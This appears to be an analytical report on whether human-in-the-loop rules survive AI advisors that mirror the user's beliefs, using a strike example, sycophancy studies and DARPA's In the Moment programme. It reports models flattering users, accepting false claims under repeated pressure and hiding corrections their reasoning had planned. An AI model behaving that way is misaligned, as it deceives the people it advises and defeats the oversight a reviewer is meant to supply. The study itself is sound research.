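# Is human judgment really in the loop if the advisor mirrors the human?

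## What a mirroring advisor is, and what human judgment is supposed to add

Keeping a human "in the loop" is a common legal safeguard on the use of artificial intelligence in grave decisions. Software may advise on whether to strike a building, treat a patient or refuse someone a benefit, so long as a person makes the final decision. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a human formally makes. A judgment requirement is a legal or policy rule that a person must exercise judgment over the decision, review it, or be able to overrule it.

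Suppose an officer tells her planning assistant that she is leaning towards striking a building, and asks whether it is clear of civilians. A family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing, and the assistant has access to the report. It still answers that the building is clear, and she approves the strike. The formal steps were followed, in that a machine advised and a human judged. But the assistant was a mirroring advisor, meaning an advisor, human or AI, whose advice depends on what the decision-maker already believes or wants. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), a notice of research on military AI, gives much the same case as a warning.

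A military AI adviser told the journalist Katrina Manson that, depending on how someone phrased the question, a chatbot could produce several wrong reasons for a strike or raid that the person already wanted. Manson reports the warning in her 2026 book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, which Ethics Unwrapped discusses in *AI Warfare and Its Implications for Behavioral Ethics*. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how such tools affect their users' judgment.

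### What the human is there for

Requirements for human judgment are meant to ensure that a person catches errors that would otherwise go through, that authority over the decision stays with a person rather than a machine or its maker, and that a named person answers for the result if it turns out badly.

A mirroring advisor weakens some of these more than others. Authority looks untouched, because the officer still makes the decision and, if anything, gets her way more easily. She also still signs the order, so her name is on file. But she can now say that the system agreed with her, and this may affect how she weighs the decision in the first place. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Manson observes that people tend to feel less responsible for mistakes when AI is involved.

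Mirroring weakens error-catching most. Reviewing a machine's recommendation is useful because the person and the machine assess the same question in different ways, and one may catch what the other missed. If the recommendation only rewords the reviewer's own opinion, the question has been assessed in just one way, and she will mostly agree with the output however carefully she examines it.

### Mirroring beliefs and mirroring goals

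The officer's leaning combines a belief about the world (the building is empty) with goals (destroying the target and keeping her own troops safe). In belief mirroring, the advisor repeats the decision-maker's view of the facts, whether or not the evidence supports it. In goal mirroring, the advisor adopts the decision-maker's values and priorities but still judges the facts independently.

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots with memory for excessive personalisation, draws a similar line between "fact-level" sycophancy, where a model accepts or reinforces a user's false statement, and "value-level" sycophancy.

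Goal mirroring is often what a commander wants from a staff. An aide who replaced her priorities with his own would be usurping the authority that a judgment requirement exists to protect. But goal mirroring can lead to belief mirroring, because how sure an advisor must be before calling a building "clear" depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a question of values. An assistant that has adopted the commander's tolerance for doubt may answer "clear" on evidence that another assistant would call unconfirmed, and she will take the answer as a statement of fact. The two kinds of mirroring stay separate only if the advisor reports the evidence as well as the verdict.

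Agreement does not prove mirroring either, since the officer may be right. Her opinion may also be evidence. If she has watched the building for two days and thinks it is empty, a sensible advisor would take that into account. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, handle this by asking a model for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion stated as the user's own. The opinion provides the same evidence in the last two conditions, so any further shift in the probability when the opinion is the user's is a response to who holds it.

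Advice can be defined as independent if it would have been the same had the decision-maker leaned the other way, except to the extent that the leaning is itself evidence. *SWAY* (2026) uses the same kind of swap when it compares a model's answers under opposite presuppositions.

### How an AI comes to mirror its user

The simplest way for an advisor to end up mirroring a person is through the prompt. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 language models 20 personal decisions, from cat names to job offers, and varied only the wording. Both options in each decision were defensible, and he tested a stated preference for each, so a model's own preference cancelled out. Stating a settled preference ("I've settled on Luna") before the question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

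Many newer models resisted the confident "right?" at the end of a sentence, but this is only somewhat reassuring. Of the 17 models in the first batch that resisted the tag, 15 agreed with a user who was merely "leaning toward" an option, as our officer was, at least as often as they did when the question was neutral.

These were matters of taste or personal choice, with one-word replies. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, studied factual claims and ordinary prose. They measured how far the support expressed in a model's answer moves when the user's apparent belief moves, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 100 means just as far. In conversation, the flagship models ranged from about zero, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 28, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, every model scored higher. The flagships then ranged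 from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, even though the test kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim plainly mattered to the user. Staff work consists largely of such tasks. For example, "Draft the justification for striking the empty warehouse" presupposes that the warehouse is empty.

The usual explanation for the prompt's influence is that models seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) dispute this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, arguing that the model mostly gives the user's assertion too much weight as evidence. They attached a false claim to factual questions that four frontier models had answered correctly. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and it made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. When the user merely reported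 that a lookup tool had returned the false claim, most of the models were swayed nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it.

If they are right, the fix has a drawback, because an advisor that resists the officer's hunch may also resist the patrol report. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also followed suggestions from a trustworthy source far less often, 27% compared with 98%, and those suggestions were correct on half of the questions.

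An advisor that remembers past conversations can also mirror the officer without her stating her leaning. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, then asked models for personal advice with and without that history. A profile distilled from the history increased overly agreeable answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Political explanations moved towards the user's outlook only when the model could infer it.

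*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), counted only inappropriate agreement, where the user's claim called for correction or resistance. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so the figure measures how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often this happens in practice. The effect varied from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The models also objected less to users who seemed closed to disagreement, who most need objections when a decision is grave. Even with no profile, inappropriate agreement averaged 34% for these users and 14% for users who seemed open to disagreement.

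Training on human approval is the cause people cite most. In the standard method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then tuned to score well with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes matters worse. For light tuning the result is short:

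change in agreement ≈ β × Cov(A, r)

Here A is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the tuning. Cov is the covariance over the answers the untuned model would give. Agreement grows if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. If the untuned model would almost never endorse the error, tuning has almost no agreement to amplify. Under heavy tuning, average rewards no longer reliably predict whether agreement will grow, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate the result.

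A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large sets of human comparisons and found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference was in cases where agreement was appropriate, so it is too simple to say that raters just like flattery. The researchers also tested training in which an AI grades the answers, and found that the grader's instructions mattered. A rubric for "social harmony" rewarded answers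 that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although its author, another language model, had been told only to reward that value. A small model trained on rubrics that stressed such values agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained on rubrics that stressed their opposites. The researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to have this effect.

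Developers can also train a model on one person's past decisions. The model learns to predict what she would have chosen, and the training doesn't distinguish her good decisions from her bad ones. If she has tended to read ambiguous video as hostile, the model will tend to as well, even when the prompt contains nothing from her.

Some mirroring is by design. Jain and colleagues review work on "mimetic models", which write emails as their user would, and on methods that let users steer a model towards their own values. This is harmless and perhaps useful for email. But if an advisor on strikes were built the same way, a test for malfunctions would miss the problem, because the advisor would be working as intended.

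### Automation bias runs the other way

The risk usually raised in discussions of human oversight is automation bias, a person's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe it as eroding the user's ability to meaningfully control the system. The effect can be strong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, recounted in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

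In that experiment the machine influenced the human, whereas a mirroring advisor is first influenced by the human and then influences her in return. This loop relies on confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to read evidence as supporting it. An officer who asks a leading question is seeking such evidence, and a mirroring advisor will supply it. Automation bias can then lead her to give her own opinion extra weight because it now comes from a computer. In *Digital Yes-Men*, the research behind the Asser Institute's warning, Kwik (2025) expects, on theoretical grounds, that sycophantic military AI will aggravate existing biases in the short term and cause overtrust across the organisation in the long term. One Princeton study quoted by Defense One measured effects on people and found that a chatbot's default manner raised users' confidence without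 bringing them closer to the truth.

Rubber-stamping and mirroring look alike to an auditor who checks the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that the human reviewer rejects. A rate close to zero could mean that reviewers approve whatever appears on the screen, like the Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ethics Unwrapped who gave each target 20 seconds and called himself "a stamp of approval". It could equally mean that the system recommends whatever its reviewers already favour.

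The remedies differ, though, and can conflict. A natural remedy for automation bias is to have the person record a view before seeing the machine's. But if that recorded view then reaches the machine, the machine can mirror it.

### Why agreement from a mirror is no evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the underlying logic in *Experts* (2001), which asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many others take each side. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing the same opinion from a follower gives no further reason to accept it, even though each follower must be exactly as reliable as the guru.

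His proof uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the officer believes the building is clear, and her advisor agrees. To find how much the agreement should add to her confidence, multiply the odds that she is right by this ratio:

P(advisor agrees, given that she is right) ÷ P(advisor agrees, given that she is wrong)

A blind follower is certain to agree with the person he follows whether she is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and his agreement doesn't change the odds that she is right. Goldman points out that the ratio is still 1 if the advisor agrees with her only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". So a vendor cannot show that a system is independent by pointing out that it sometimes disagrees with its users. The vendor has to show that it disagrees more often when they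 are wrong than when they are right.

To see how much is lost, suppose the officer is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions of this kind, which is odds of 4 to 1. An independent advisor who is also right 80% of the time will agree with her in 80% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong. Agreement is 4 times as likely when she is right, so it should raise the odds to 16 to 1 and her confidence to 94%. Agreement from a full mirror leaves her confidence at 80%. An advisor that copies her half the time and judges independently the other half agrees in 90% of the cases where she is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of those where she is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Its agreement is 1.5 times as likely when she is right, so it should raise the odds to 6 to 1 and her confidence to 86%. Over 1,000 decisions, 200 of them mistaken, the three advisors compare as follows.

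| Advisor | Cases where it agrees with her | How often she is right when it agrees | Her errors that it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 680 | 94% | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Copies half the time | 840 | 86% | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Full mirror | 1,000 | 80% | 0 of 200 |

All three advisors are right 80% of the time, so scoring their accuracy on her cases would not tell them apart. The half-copier's objections are also as informative as the independent advisor's, since she is wrong half the time when either one disagrees with her. Copying does harm by removing objections. An officer who mistakes a full mirror for an independent advisor will think she has a 6% chance of being wrong when the true figure is 20%.

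The 94% figure is a best case because it assumes that the officer and the advisor make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty intelligence report, they will both be wrong, even though the advisor isn't mirroring the officer and would have given the same answer whichever way she leaned. Goldman thinks such shared influences are very common among experts in the same field.

He also describes two ways a second opinion can deserve weight. The advisor may reach it without relying on the first person at all, as a separate eyewitness would. Or the advisor may listen to her reasons, look for objections she never considered, and agree only after those objections fail. So an advisor can hear the officer's view and still be useful, provided the advisor could have disagreed with her.

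Even an advisor that reasons perfectly can mislead her if she doesn't realize that its answer already includes her opinion. Suppose it counts her opinion as evidence, combines it with its own evidence, and correctly reports that the building is 94% likely to be clear. If she takes that figure as fresh support for her own 80% estimate, she counts her opinion twice and arrives at more than 98%. She needs the advisor to tell her what the evidence other than her own opinion shows.

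A rule requiring human judgment can govern the advisor, by requiring advice that does not shift with the user's leaning, or it can govern the human, by requiring a person who can reach a conclusion without depending on the machine. The second requirement is aimed at automation bias. An officer who has a firm opinion, and whose advisor mirrors it, would meet that requirement easily because the conclusion was hers from the start. An assessment of any such rule should therefore ask whether it requires the advisor to be independent of the human, the human to be independent of the advisor, or neither.

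## Experiments on what agreeable AI advice does to decisions

When an advisor mirrors the person it advises, its agreement is no evidence that the person is right. But people might see through the mirroring, ignore it, or learn something useful from the rest of the conversation. Three studies from 2026 measured what happens, and their results seem at first to conflict. In two of them, agreeable AI made people more confident without giving them better grounds for confidence. In the third, which covered the widest range of decisions, an AI that favoured people's first leanings still moved their choices away from those leanings.

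### How a rational person can grow surer without learning anything

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) begins with a person who has no confirmation bias, wants only the truth, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Her one mistake is to treat the chatbot's examples as a fair sample of the world when the chatbot has picked them to suit her.

Call the evidence she starts with d₀, and her belief in each hypothesis h, given that evidence, p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, and tells the chatbot. The model assumes that she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs, so that if she thinks a hypothesis 80% likely she names it 80% of the time. The chatbot gives her a new piece of data, d₁, and she updates:

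p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and samples d₁ from the true process. Over many rounds, the hypothesis that best predicts the real data gains on the others, and if one of her hypotheses is true, her belief in it approaches certainty. A sycophantic chatbot instead samples d₁ from p(d | h*), the data she would expect if h* were true. She doesn't know this, so she does the same calculation.

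To find where this leaves her on average, consider how likely she is to receive any particular d₁. For each hypothesis she might name, multiply the chance that she names it by the chance that it would produce d₁, then add up the results. That sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, the number she divides by so that her new beliefs add up to 1. The two cancel, which leaves:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

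On average, she ends the conversation with the beliefs she brought to it. Those average final beliefs don't depend on the true state of the world, so further rounds won't bring her any closer to it.

Any one person's beliefs do move, though. Suppose the officer thinks a building is 80% likely to be clear, and a sensor gives a "quiet" reading 75% of the time in an empty building and 25% of the time in an occupied one. Her assistant picks readings in the proportions expected if her latest proposal were true. If she proposes "clear", one reading moves her to about 84% on average. If she proposes "occupied", it moves her to about 66%. Weighting these results by the 80% and 20% chances she gives each possibility brings the average back to 80%. But she will probably propose "clear" and stay with it. After eight readings in the expected mix, six quiet and two busy, her odds have gone from 4 to 1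 to 324 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure the building is clear, whether or not anyone is inside.

The assumption that she names hypotheses at random makes the chatbot look better. If she always names her favourite, even the average belief rises, in this example to 84% after a single reading.

The result also depends on her not knowing what the chatbot is doing. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic but not how sycophantic it was. These users spiralled into confident error much less often than naive ones, but still more often than they did with a chatbot that made things up without regard to their views. They quickly detected an extremely sycophantic chatbot because its answers tracked their messages so closely. So warning officials about mirroring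 should help, but probably least with an advisor that mirrors them only some of the time.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 online participants, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule. The groups differed in how the agent chose the sequence.

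| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the agent was told to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but not which sequences to show, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. People using an unmodified chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and people who were flattered did no worse than either group. This suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the compliments. A participant who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has seen nothing false, but she never sees 10-2-44, which would have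 refuted her guess.

About half as many participants found the rule with the agent that deliberately contradicted them as with random sequences, although this was not a planned comparison. Only the random sequences were independent of participants' beliefs, because what an advisor says when it always argues the other side still depends on what they believe.

The headline contrast between 29.5% and 5.9% was exploratory too, and the planned tests of discovery gave weaker results. The difference between the confirming and contradicting agents could easily be chance, and the default chatbot's disadvantage against the contradicting agent was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test. The confidence results were planned and much clearer, but they are harder to interpret because 16.1% of the random-sequence group left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming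 group.

The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well. The true rule is broader than most people's first guess, so an agent can keep confirming that guess indefinitely using only true examples. This would be harder with many real questions. Every group also had an AI of some kind, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better alone.

### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied questions on which people have more pride at stake than in a number puzzle and want to hear that they were right.

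The researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts describing something the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. A third set of prompts described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the cases where they gave a clear verdict.

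Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effect on people. In two, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed them or sided with the community. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

People who received affirmation felt more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined dilemmas and 1.04 points in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the dilemmas and 0.49 points in the chats, or between 10% and 28%. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who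 had read an affirming one. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The researchers gave some replies a warm tone and others a machine-like one, but this made no significant difference to these judgments. They also told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated its advice lower, but affirmation swayed them just as much. Labeling advice as machine-generated may therefore do little to reduce the influence of mirroring.

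Affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who saw the advisor as more objective, both on their sense of being right and on their willingness to make repairs. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models had only echoed them. The researchers measured perceived objectivity but did not assign it, so they cannot say that it caused the stronger effect. The pattern is still worrying for decision-support systems, which appeal to agencies partly because they look more impartial than a colleague.

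### Thirty decisions, with and without AI

Unlike the other two studies, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that decided without AI. Each of the 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, investing in a fund, forecasting a company's earnings, estimating a tax bill and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. The economists took the tasks from an earlier study by other researchers, so they could not pick ones that favoured a particular result.

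For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided straight away. Others chatted for up to four minutes with either a baseline chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT or one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. By default, the participant's opening message stated their leaning.

The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the participant's side. In all 30 tasks, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised.

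The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other. Without AI, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. A conversation with the baseline chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both groups moved towards the middle by roughly the same amount. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. It widened by a margin close to statistically significant in only one task, which asked how much to pay for coffee. The effect did not depend significantly on whether a task was moral, strategic or complex, or whether it had a correct answer.

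The extra instruction made the second chatbot 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the participant's side, and increased the share of supporting considerations to 77%. With this chatbot, the narrowing fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The added sycophancy therefore cancelled the benefit of the conversation, but it did not push people further apart than they would have been without the chatbot.

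Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap on these tasks. Only 10% predicted that the gap would narrow as much as it did.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. On tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the baseline conversation than with no AI. Two other explanations fit the data less well. If people were reacting against obvious flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have driven them further from their leanings, but it did the opposite. If they only benefited from extra time to think, what the chatbot told them should not have mattered, but it did.

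### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies' different comparison groups explain much of the conflict between their results. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that affirmed people with one that disapproved of them. They had no group without AI and no group with a neutral AI, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore show that the two kinds of advice lead to different outcomes, but not how much of the difference comes from affirmation pushing people one way and how much from criticism pushing them the other.

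Conlon and Schwardmann's data would look similar without their control group. The gap between opposing camps was about 0.18 standard deviations wider after the more sycophantic chat than after the baseline one, so comparing only those two groups would have led to the correct conclusion that sycophancy polarises decisions. Comparing both with the control group shows that the baseline chatbot helped and the more sycophantic one did not.

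The choice of comparison probably explains another disagreement between the studies. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the affirming AI's quality 9% to 15% higher than the disapproving one's, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline. People may well prefer agreement to criticism without wanting more agreement than a typical chatbot already offers.

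The relevant comparison depends on a rule's purpose. An agency deciding whether to buy an advisory system would want to know whether officials decide better with it than without it, and Conlon and Schwardmann's result is encouraging on that question. But a judgment requirement is meant to catch errors, so mirroring should be compared with independent advice, and in all three studies it has a drawback by that comparison.

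The amount of new information in the advice explains much of the remaining difference. In the number puzzle, the AI's main contribution was the next sequence, and a sequence that fitted the participant's guess gave her almost no new information. In the 30 decisions, by contrast, 38% of the points the baseline chatbot raised went against the participant's leaning, and some were presumably new to her. Across tasks, a larger share of supporting arguments went with less narrowing, and that share predicted narrowing better than agreement or flattery did. This is consistent with the puzzle experiment, where praise without instructions about the examples did no particular harm.

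Raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% reduced the narrowing of the gap by 0.18 standard deviations. If the relationship stayed linear, an advisor that offered only supporting arguments would widen the gap by roughly 0.2 standard deviations instead of narrowing it. This extrapolates beyond anything Conlon and Schwardmann tested, but it would make their results consistent with the theory, in which the chatbot returns only what the user's hypothesis predicts.

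A third possible explanation is that beliefs and choices respond differently. Cheng and colleagues mostly measured feelings and intentions, and Batista and Griffiths measured a guess and people's confidence in it. Most of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's work involved real money, though seldom more than a few dollars. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. People found advice from a language model much more convincing than advice from a human, but neither kind of advice changed their incentivised behaviour. Average confidence was 82.7 after AI advice, 83.4 after human advice and 78.7 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be chance.

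In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the baseline chatbot made participants more certain of their decisions, which is reasonable given that their errors shrank. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but appeared to reduce errors by less. This is a milder form of what Batista and Griffiths predicted. It matters for human oversight because an official who feels surer than she should has less reason to ask for another opinion.

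Finally, the studies put people in different positions. In the imagined dilemmas of Cheng and colleagues, the community consensus was that the participant was at fault, so affirmation was nearly always the wrong advice. In the 30 economic decisions, many first leanings were reasonable and nobody's self-respect was at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when self-respect is at stake. Official decisions can resemble either setting. A caseworker assessing a new claim is closer to the economic tasks, while one reconsidering her own refusal after a complaint is closer to the person in the dilemmas wondering whether to apologise.

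### Trained officials, high stakes and long use

All three studies tested members of the public in sessions of a few minutes to about an hour. Participants lost little or nothing if they answered wrongly. None of the studies asked people to approve or reject a machine's recommendation, so they don't measure how often people would override a machine or how many of its errors they would catch.

Experiments on doctors are closer to professional practice, though they tend to test one half of the loop at a time. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 247 physicians worked through difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and received one of three types of AI advice on all but one of their cases. A panel of five specialists had already scored every possible treatment. The researchers knew that the AI performed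 poorly on complex cases and wanted to see what physicians would do with imperfect advice. The experiment varied the type of advice, but not whether it followed the physician's own leaning.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested physicians on radiology cases and found that the format of the advice had a large effect. Compared with no advice, a standard answer improved accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance. The way a system presents its advice can affect professionals' decisions even when it doesn't mirror them.

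*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether models catch clinicians' mistakes or conform to them. Simulated clinicians argued for their own diagnosis over several turns, sometimes when the model had started out right and the clinician was wrong. As the title indicates, their input could steer models toward either accurate or harmful recommendations. Because the clinicians were simulated, the experiment cannot show what a real doctor does when the AI repeats her own mistaken diagnosis back to her.

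A trained analyst may spot an empty argument that an online participant would miss, but she may also hold her first view more firmly and ask more leading questions. Wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced mammogram readers, which is a reason not to count on training.

The evidence on long-term use is thin and mixed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's sample, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less. That is mildly reassuring, although frequent users may differ from others in many ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people over weeks of discussing personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time but did not increase their intellectual humility, and dealing with the people close to them came to feel like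 more effort. If the same happened at work, an official might consult her colleagues less and lose a source of disagreement that no software setting could replace. This is a guess, because nobody in the study was at work.

### How sycophantic leading models are now

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them offered more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and about two thirds were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot. The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

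Testing a model on a single reply may understate the problem. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who challenged the model under test for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. One set of 100 conversations began with a question that assumed something false, and another with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. A model counted as giving in only if it asserted the user's false claim as its own unqualified view.

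| Model | False assumption: gave in within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: gave in within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In 2% to 8% of the cases counted in the false-assumption columns, the model never gave the correct answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, which may have biased its own scores, though a human checker agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time. Few officers would argue with their software for 25 turns, but five turns is an ordinary conversation, and by then three of the four models had accepted at least 40% of the false assumptions.

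Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, they found that it still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns in which the model gave in. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply agreed and left the note out. A person who sees only the reply would miss the correction, but an auditor with access to the reasoning might find it.

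Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a slight increase in excessively discouraging or moralising replies. This is compatible with a 74% rate of giving in under prolonged pressure, because Anthropic's claim only compares the model with an older one.

Measured sycophancy also depends on how people reach the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared 20-turn conversations in the ordinary ChatGPT interface with similar ones through the API, the programming connection that researchers normally use, and found large differences in behaviour. In the ordinary interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o. According to TechTarget, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found almost no sycophancy when users asked a question, and 24 percentage points more when they stated the same claim as a fact. The gap grew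 as users sounded more certain. An agency that wants to know how far its own system mirrors its staff would have to test that system with the prompts its staff actually write.

It would also have to test the instructions that the agency or its contractor has given the system, because a model may go along with whoever wrote them as well as with its users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) that asks it to assert something it knows to be false, when it judges that the falsehood would do little harm. In an official system, those instructions could carry an organisation's leaning to everyone who asks for advice.

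## DARPA's In the Moment programme: an advisor built to resemble the decision-maker

The chatbots in those experiments agreed with people because of how developers had trained them, or because a researcher had told them to. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, has funded a programme that deliberately designs an advisor to resemble the decision-maker. DARPA's reasons are the best available case that mirroring can strengthen human control.

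DARPA (2022) announced In the Moment (ITM) with the observation that two seasoned military leaders may decide differently in the same situation, often with no single right answer. The programme's main test case is medical triage, deciding which casualties to treat first when there isn't enough help for everyone. Developers usually test an AI system against answers that experts agree on, but in difficult triage cases the experts disagree. The call for proposals, *In the Moment*, therefore proposes instead to base trust in an algorithm on whether it shares the characteristics that guide trusted human decision-makers.

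Trust here means only a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision over to the algorithm. DARPA wanted algorithms that could eventually decide with no human in the loop, and it excluded approaches that needed a person to make the difficult decisions. But contractors also describe ITM's algorithms as decision support, and an organisation that had to keep a human decision-maker could use one as an advisor.

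In one of DARPA's two examples, soldiers with little medical training use an algorithm modelled on a group of highly experienced triage experts. In the other, developers fine-tune an algorithm to the commander of a combat support hospital, a senior surgeon who would probably be held responsible for its decisions. Only the hospital algorithm mirrors its user. The soldiers' own views have no effect on the advice their algorithm gives.

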